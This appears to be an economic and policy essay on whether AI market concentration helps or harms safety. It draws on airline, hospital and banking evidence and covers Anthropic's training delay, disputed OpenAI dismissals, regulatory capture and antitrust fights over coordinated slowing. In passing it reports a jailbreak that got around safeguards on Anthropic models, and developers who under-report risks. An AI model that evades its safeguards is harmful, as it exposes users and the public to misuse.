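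The result reverses if the customers most likely to leave care the most about reliability. A bank with a large legal department, for example, may demand the most reliability and also be the most able to change supplier. A dominant developer might then give every customer the reliability that banks demand, or sell that level of reliability only to banks.

Damage to outsiders is a separate problem. Suppose the accident that costs the industry $10 billion also does $30 billion of damage to people who never bought the product. Preventing it would cost $12 billion, much less than the total harm of $40 billion. But even a developer with the whole market would bear only $10 billion of that harm, so it wouldn't pay for prevention.

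Liability law can correct this by making the developer pay for the harm it causes, but a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up worth $2 billion would have no reason to spend $12 billion on preventing an accident that could cost it at most $2 billion. A company worth $1 trillion would have to pay the full damages. Without liability, even a large developer would ignore the harm to outsiders. Liability gives it a stronger reason to prevent that harm than it gives a small developer, which might go bankrupt before it had compensated the victims.

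Amodei wants AI regulation to leave existing liability in place. He writes that complying with the rules "should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz, who is usually more worried about AI than Amodei, agrees on both points.

The hope of becoming dominant may also do harm before any developer succeeds. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that developers expect one winner to take most of the market, which tempts them to test too little and under-report risks to release models sooner. Many of them work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models and would benefit from a less concentrated market. But their argument fits the racing model, in which developers take fewer precautions when the difference between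 winning and losing is larger. A market on its way to monopoly could be more dangerous than a stable monopoly or a market that no developer expects to dominate.

### One model as a single point of failure

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to schedule operations, and any given model has a 5% chance each year of a fault that stops all the hospitals using it. If every hospital uses the same model, there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 stop at once. If five models serve 20 hospitals each and fail independently, the chance that all 100 stop in the same year is about one in three million, though the chance that at least one model fails rises from 5% to 23%. The average number of hospitals affected is five a year in both cases, but when only 20 stop, the other 80 can take their urgent patients.

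A failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

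Customers did little to punish CrowdStrike. Later that year the company reported that it had kept 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, down less than half a percentage point. It had offered them extra products to make up for the failure, and many may have believed that it wouldn't make the same mistake again. But replacing security software on thousands of computers is also slow and expensive. A company that has connected one developer's agents to its payroll and customer records would find it similarly hard to switch.

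Using several models gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Using several suppliers would therefore protect customers better against outages and bad updates than against errors of judgement that most models share.

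One advantage of concentration is that a dominant developer that discovers a flaw can fix it for almost everyone in a day, while the owners of thousands of copies of an open-weight model may never install the fix.

### What airlines, hospitals and banks suggest

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether airlines in financial trouble have more accidents. She compared the operating profit of each of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with its accident rate the following year. An airline whose profit margin was five percentage points higher had about 5% fewer accidents. The relationship was strongest among smaller airlines.

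Rose's finding that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents supports the argument that competition can endanger safety by reducing profits, but Rose measured profit, not market power. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which let new companies enter and compete on price, and the fatal accident rate continued to fall. Better aircraft, training and navigation had more effect than any loss of profit, and safety regulation stayed in force. If the link between profit and safety also held for AI developers, OpenAI's heavy losses would be a reason to worry more about it than about Anthropic.

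The market for large passenger jets shows that two companies are enough for a dangerous race. Airbus began selling the more efficient A320neo in late 2010, and Boeing responded by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. Boeing had half the market and a great deal to lose, but two of the updated jets, the 737 MAX, crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion, but many airlines kept their orders because Airbus had a waiting list of several years.

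**Hospitals.** *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan, 2000) studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. The government set the price of their treatment, so hospitals could compete for them only on quality. Because better hospitals can attract more patients, the paper measured concentration using the number of patients each hospital would be expected to treat based on where people lived. By 1991, patients in the most concentrated markets were 4.4% more likely to die within a year than patients in the least concentrated ones.

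This is strong evidence that competition can improve safety when prices are fixed. But AI developers set their own prices, so a developer could respond to competition with a cheaper and less careful product. Bad heart attack treatment also harms the hospital's own patients, whereas a cyberattack carried out with AI can harm people who aren't the developer's customers.

A bank with market power can expect good profits for many years, which gives it a reason not to risk bankruptcy. Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of earning $30 million, for an expected gain of $27 million, and a 10% chance of bankrupting the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, its expected loss is $10 million, so it makes the investment. If they are worth $500 million, its expected loss is $50 million, so it refuses.

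In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) used this idea to explain why American bank failures rose to about 200 a year in the late 1980s, after states and the federal government had removed many limits on competition. He studied large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using the ratio of a bank's market value to its accounting value as a sign of market power. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered these banks safer.

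Later research produced mixed results. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, used the fact that American states let in out-of-state banks at different times. Banks that faced more competition as a result took more risks, as Keeley would have expected. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013) found in Spanish data that banks with more power over the price of loans had fewer bad loans, but they found no link between bad loans and the usual measures of market concentration.

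Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, both in a sample of about 2,500 American banks and in one of about 2,600 banks in 134 developing and emerging economies. One explanation is that a bank with market power charges higher interest, and its borrowers then take bigger risks to pay it. If a dominant AI developer charged high enough prices, its customers might also take more risk, by checking its agents' work less often to save money.

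Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking systems had fewer crises, but so did countries with fewer legal barriers to new banks. A few large banks that still face competition may therefore be safer than many weak banks or a few protected ones. If AI is similar, the safest developers would be profitable companies that could still lose their customers.

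Banks and airlines also have regulators who inspect them and can close them down. The evidence from both industries shows how competition affects companies that must meet a minimum standard, so it may apply less to developers that mostly set their own.

### Spending by AI developers

The most direct test would compare developers' market shares with their safety spending, but outsiders lack comparable figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he doesn't give a number. Even a published figure would be hard to interpret, because safety spending can also serve a company's commercial interests. Better security protects the company's most valuable asset as well as protecting the public from stolen models, and work on making agents follow instructions both prevents accidents and makes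 the agents easier to sell.

In July 2023, when OpenAI had a clear technical lead, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Its lead had narrowed by then, so competition may have been the reason, but the case also shows that a leading developer's safety pledge guarantees little when nobody can enforce it.

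### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security of its trained parameters. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a second measure, which the company calls an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

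At the rate Zhang and colleagues estimated, a leading developer that stops releasing models loses about 21% of its market share in six weeks. If Anthropic's next model arrived six weeks late and the company released nothing else in the meantime, it might lose roughly $0.9 billion of revenue over those weeks, based on its third-quarter sales. The real loss is probably smaller, because large companies switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers and Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

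Anthropic could easily afford the delay after its record share sale earlier in the month. A developer with OpenAI's losses would find it harder. The delay is some evidence that developers in a strong market position can more easily afford to be cautious. But the beliefs of Anthropic's founders could explain the delay just as well, and OpenAI, in a weaker position, also paused training after the Hugging Face break-in.

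Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's October filing that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic announced its own delay only 11 days after its shares began trading. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale, and that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself.

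The effect on AI progress may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The group considers this estimate slightly too low. It also estimates that keeping the 14-day wait in place while AI increasingly automated its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

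Those estimates assume that AI will reach such milestones, so they don't apply directly to a world without AGI. If progress levelled off, a delay would mainly give a developer time to fix problems before customers relied on a new model. It would also put the developer at less of a disadvantage, since rivals would have fewer improvements to release in the meantime.

ABC News reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier speed.

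Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company is making a sacrifice or just changing its schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public promise would encourage employees to expose it if it were false.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can pull others along in a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company but still works for others. This approach also needs competitors, because if Anthropic were the only large employer of AI researchers, recruits would have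 no other company to turn down and Anthropic would have no rival to match. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to appear the most concerned about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers to a more capable model.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News, the company said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI didn't give details.

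The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

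If the researchers are right, a developer under heavy commercial pressure punished people for being too open about its problems, as the racing argument implies it would. If OpenAI is right, this was an ordinary dispute about confidential information. The published evidence doesn't show which account is correct, and one case couldn't show how a company with a larger market share would have behaved.

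Safety researchers have more options when there are several large developers. A dismissed researcher can find similar work elsewhere, and a company that treats its safety staff badly risks losing them to a competitor. With only one developer, a researcher with safety concerns would have to keep quiet or leave the field. A dominant developer might be able to pay for a much larger safety team, but the public would depend more on that team's willingness to report bad news.

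## Could dominant developers capture their regulators?

Regulatory capture is regulation made or enforced in the interest of the regulated industry instead of the public. The leading AI developers have enough money and expertise to attempt it. In 2026, however, they disagreed with one another about what the rules should be, and did not always get the rules they wanted. If one or two of them came to dominate the market, they would have more to gain from favorable rules, and regulators would have fewer experts at rival companies to consult.

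### How a company can profit from its own regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they can't do alone, such as keep out new competitors. Part of his evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States with many farm trucks allowed heavier loads, as did states where railways carried freight mainly over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limits therefore reflected the interests of farmers and railways as well as the condition of the roads.

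Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a few companies can defeat a much larger public. If a rule raises AI prices by $1 billion a year for 100 million customers, each customer loses $10, which is hardly worth writing to Congress about. If four developers split the gain equally, each gets $250 million. Each may still be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others, but a monopolist would gain the full $1 billion and have no other developer to rely on.

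A company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more, as Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds 5 cents to a leading developer's cost per use and 30 cents to its rivals' costs, and the rivals raise their prices by 30 cents. The leader can raise its own price by 20 cents, earn 15 cents more on each use, and still become cheaper relative to its rivals. On a billion uses a year, it earns another $150 million without the losses of a price war.

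Safety rules can have this effect because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A developer must test a model and write a risk assessment whether the developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The table shows the burden of a rule that costs every developer $20 million a year. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualized from the third quarter.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
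|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | 40% |
| Mid-sized company | $500 million | 4% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.03% |

In the simple model of market entry used earlier to analyze cheap code, a market that supports four companies would support only three if compliance raised the fixed cost of entry by 50%.

Waiting for approval is expensive too. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $60 million during a 90-day review, while an established developer goes on selling its existing models. Some rules would exclude certain competitors however much they spent on compliance. For example, a company that had published a model's parameters could not comply with a law requiring it to monitor every user or withdraw the model if it proved dangerous. There might be good safety reasons for such a law, but it would also remove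 the leaders' cheapest competition.

Exemptions for smaller developers can reverse the advantage that regulation gives large ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cited this threshold in August 2026 in response to the charge that Anthropic wanted regulation to protect itself. He wrote that the company tries to propose policies that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors, and that it favours stricter tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones.

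That second kind of exemption depends on a gap between leaders and followers. If progress levelled off and the followers caught up, the strictest tests would apply to all of them, including small companies with open-weight models. An exemption based on revenue would still protect a small developer whose model was as good as Anthropic's.

### Lobbying and campaign money

In an early study of industry influence, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show which methods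 the experts had noticed or suspected, but not how often those methods worked.

Lobbying spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

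Older companies still spend more on lobbying than the newer developers. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, close to their usual amounts. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("The AI giants are pouring money into lobbying"). A company doesn't need a dominant position to afford this much lobbying, since Anthropic spent roughly two cents on it for every $100 of its approximately $16.2 billion in revenue over those six months.

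Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre, which campaigns for stricter election-finance laws, thinks the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily to resist close regulation.

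The AI industry's political donors disagreed about regulation. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worked to block state AI rules and defeat lawmakers who promoted them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. A single dominant developer would face no such opposition from within the industry.

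### Expertise, staff and standards

Regulators need to understand the models they regulate, and the people who understand them best usually work for the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to dominant technology companies for advice, although those companies have a stake in the answer. Capture can happen without bribery, because an honest official who hears only from developers may come to see every problem as they do.

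Aviation shows how heavily a regulator can come to rely on a dominant company. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The agency didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to the plane's two crashes. A regulator that supervises several companies can at least compare their methods and ask each about the others' claims.

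Staff who move between government and industry bring useful knowledge, but also loyalties and the hope of a better-paid job. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, moved to Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano had earlier moved from OpenAI to his own research organisation and then to the institute. Neither move is evidence of misconduct.

Research on other industries gives mixed evidence on whether moving between government and private jobs leads to capture. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, so clients had been paying for connections as well as knowledge. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally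 been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show future employers how good they were.

Companies can also influence technical standards, which governments often turn into law. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Steel-pipe makers said that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which may have been a real danger. But they won by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they had done.

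Amodei has supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. It could hire experts quickly, but its independence would depend on who paid for it and chose its board. Lina Khan, who led the FTC until 2025, has rejected a less formal arrangement, a "constitution" that AI leaders signed to police themselves. "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure," she told ABC News in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

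### Governments that depend on developers

A government that runs its tax offices or armed forces on one company's models may hesitate to punish that company. If moving to another supplier would take two years, a threat to stop buying isn't very convincing. Governments may also want to protect a national champion from foreign competition.

The American government treated AI developers inconsistently in June 2026. President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release. Newsday reports that participation is voluntary. The final order allowed the government 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the change the AI industry's "latest victory".

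Less than two weeks later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access to them. According to Masnick (2026), the government acted after Amazon warned it about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The administration was willing to act against a leading developer. But Amazon is Anthropic's competitor as well as its investor and supplier, so the episode also shows that a large company can prompt government action against a rival, whatever its motive.

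Outsiders have trouble judging such decisions because the government's review framework is confidential. In September, a coalition of groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### The dispute over coordinated slowing

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of AI progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

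The legal problem is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even well-intentioned ones. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that the association couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

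Two days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026) reports these events in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration later called the companies'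 request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption the companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called for a narrow one.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and are seeking an injunction and triple damages. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

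The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the legal risk. They have no leaked documents or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their case has an obvious gap, because American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to anything. Lehane's statement shows that the companies were in contact, but not what they decided. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its training would not break Section 1 if the company made it alone.

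Critics also doubted that an exemption was necessary. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is milder, writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies weigh safety against competition, because the agencies have no expertise in safety. At least one thought explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber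 is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the profession.

Guidance would protect the companies less than an exemption would. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" saying it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop private lawsuits like the one in California. If companies register a joint research venture, an existing law limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. The agencies are also revising their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

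Even a sincere safety agreement could bring developers the gains of a cartel. If four developers each spend $20 billion a year on research and agree to cut it by a quarter, they save $20 billion a year between them, and none falls behind the others. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. Slower progress in that case meant more smog, but slowing AI research might protect the public. An authority would have to decide whether a particular agreement would harm or protect the public, and much of the evidence would come from the companies.

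Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing AI development. If every developer moved at half speed, followers would take about twice as long to catch up. Amodei replies that Anthropic would prefer to slow only the best models and let followers advance, which would shorten its lead. Whether a slowdown protected the leaders would therefore depend on details that the companies might settle in private.

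If progress levelled off by itself, an antitrust exemption that let developers agree to slow it would lose most of its safety purpose. But developers could still use it to discuss release dates or which features to withhold, so an exemption without an end date would become more dangerous to competition over time. Developers don't need an exemption to lobby together for a legal limit on the pace of development. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that railways could campaign together for laws against truckers without breaking antitrust law, even if their aim was to hurt a competitor.

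### Licensing bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to POGO. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Backers | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
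| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Include one Republican | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, which the super PACs backed by OpenAI have been fighting.

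Anthropic has asked for much of this. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block dangerous models. He also wanted mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In November, Amodei also proposed evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Those ideas resemble the SAFE AI Act, but that doesn't show who influenced whom.

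David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes a licensing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argues that models would wait in long queues and that China would not accept the same limits (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares strict AI rules to an approval process that brand-name drug companies design to keep out cheap generics.

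Aviation again shows the difference between good and bad licensing. From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which asked whether the public needed another airline on a route and let existing airlines object. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications to enter the main scheduled market and approved none. The FAA also had to approve each airline, but it asked whether the airline could fly safely. Deregulation in 1978 removed the board's control over entry but kept the FAA's safety rules. The proposals for AI resemble the FAA's approval, but they would still need clear standards and deadlines to avoid keeping new companies out as the board did.

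Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) objects that their bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. If AGI never arrived, only the ban on precursors would affect anyone, and it could remove products that people already used.

### Telling capture from public interest

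A rule can make money for a company and still be a good rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. The limits worked, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to sell substitutes.

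Groups other than AI developers might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. It expects pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens. For example, a bar association might persuade a regulator to ban safe, cheap AI legal advice, which would protect law firms from competition but deny their clients lower prices.

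In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss complain that people often allege capture on thin evidence. They ask accusers to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this. Intent is hard to prove, but a company's choice between two versions of a rule can reveal a good deal about it.

Suppose ten developers must each pay $20 million for tests that prevent $1 billion of expected harm to the public. Two can't afford it and leave the market, and customers then pay $300 million more because there is less competition. The net benefit is still $540 million after subtracting these higher prices and the other eight developers' testing costs. If the government instead paid $25 million to test each developer's model, nobody would have to leave and the net benefit would be $750 million. A company that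 supported the testing requirement, citing its safety benefits, but opposed government-funded testing would probably be seeking protection from competitors.

A company's record over time also helps show whether it is trying to capture its regulators. Anthropic supported SB 53, which puts more duties on Anthropic than on small competitors, and this is some evidence against capture. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting such rules after losing its lead, or supported one that threatened a large part of its revenue. OpenAI's position deserves the same scrutiny, since a developer can benefit as much from weak rules as from rules that exclude competitors.

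Regulators' decisions can also show whether they have been captured. A working safety agency should sometimes reject a dominant developer's model and approve a newcomer's, and it should publish enough of its evidence for independent researchers to check. If it always approved the largest companies' models while small companies waited for months, it would need to show that the small companies' models were more dangerous. Nobody can test the American reviews this way while their framework remains secret.

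## What would concentration do to a later race for more capable AI?

AI progress could level off for years and then resume when someone finds a new method. Developers that dominated the market by then would enter the new race with more money and computing power than anyone else. But they would have less reason than a newcomer to start it, because a breakthrough would replace products that already earned them large profits. They would have more reason if they expected somebody else to find the breakthrough first.

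### What dominant developers would still have

If models stopped improving in 2027 and the new method appeared in 2035, little of any developer's technical lead would remain. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such leads shrink by about 40 to 50% a year as rivals catch up.

Computing capacity would keep part of its value. Companies write off AI chips over five or six years, so most chips from 2027 would be obsolete by then. The data center sites would still be useful because electricity is hard to get. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. A developer with a powered site could install new chips while newcomers were still waiting for power.

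Cash would be as useful as before, although shareholders might have demanded most of it during years when there was little to invest in. Staff would be harder to keep. A developer that had cut its research would have lost many of the people best able to understand a new method, though it would still employ engineers who could run a large data centre. Usage data would be valuable if the new method learned from records of human work, but much less valuable if it learned mainly from its own experiments.

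Of a leading developer's advantages, its customers and political ties depend least on the technology. A developer already connected to a bank's records could offer the bank a new model as soon as it was ready, and officials who had consulted the developer for ten years would probably ask its opinion of the new method too. These advantages would protect the developer from a rival whose model was slightly better or arrived a few months earlier, but perhaps not from one whose model could do work that the old models couldn't.

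### Paying to keep a newcomer out

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist may pay more for an invention than a newcomer would, just to keep the newcomer out. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion, and a start-up offers the highest bidder a new method that is about as good as the old one. If a newcomer buys it, the two companies compete and earn $40 billion each.

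The newcomer will therefore pay up to $40 billion. The monopolist will pay up to $60 billion, the difference between earning $100 billion alone and $40 billion alongside a competitor. It can outbid the newcomer even if it never uses the method, because competition would reduce the industry's total profit from $100 billion to $80 billion.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, lists the assumptions behind this result. One is that the newcomer has only one way to enter the market. If it could enter with either of two methods, the monopolist would have to buy both for at least $40 billion each. The total would be at least $80 billion, more than the $60 billion the monopolist is protecting.

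Another assumption is that the newcomer can't resell the method to the monopolist. Suppose it can, and the two would agree on a price of $50 billion, halfway between what the method is worth to each. The newcomer would then bid up to $50 billion in the auction. The monopolist wouldn't bid more either, since it could buy the method later at that price. The monopoly would survive whoever won the auction, unless a competition authority blocked the resale.

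The result also depends on there being only one established company. Suppose three developers earn $25 billion each, and a fourth would reduce everyone's profit to $15 billion. Keeping the newcomer out is worth $30 billion to the three together but only $10 billion to each, less than the $15 billion the newcomer would pay to get in. Each developer would also prefer that another one paid to keep the newcomer out. Three companies received most of the spending on model access in 2026, so this kind of pre-emption would become a serious danger only if the market became more concentrated or the leaders acted together.

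### Less to gain from a breakthrough

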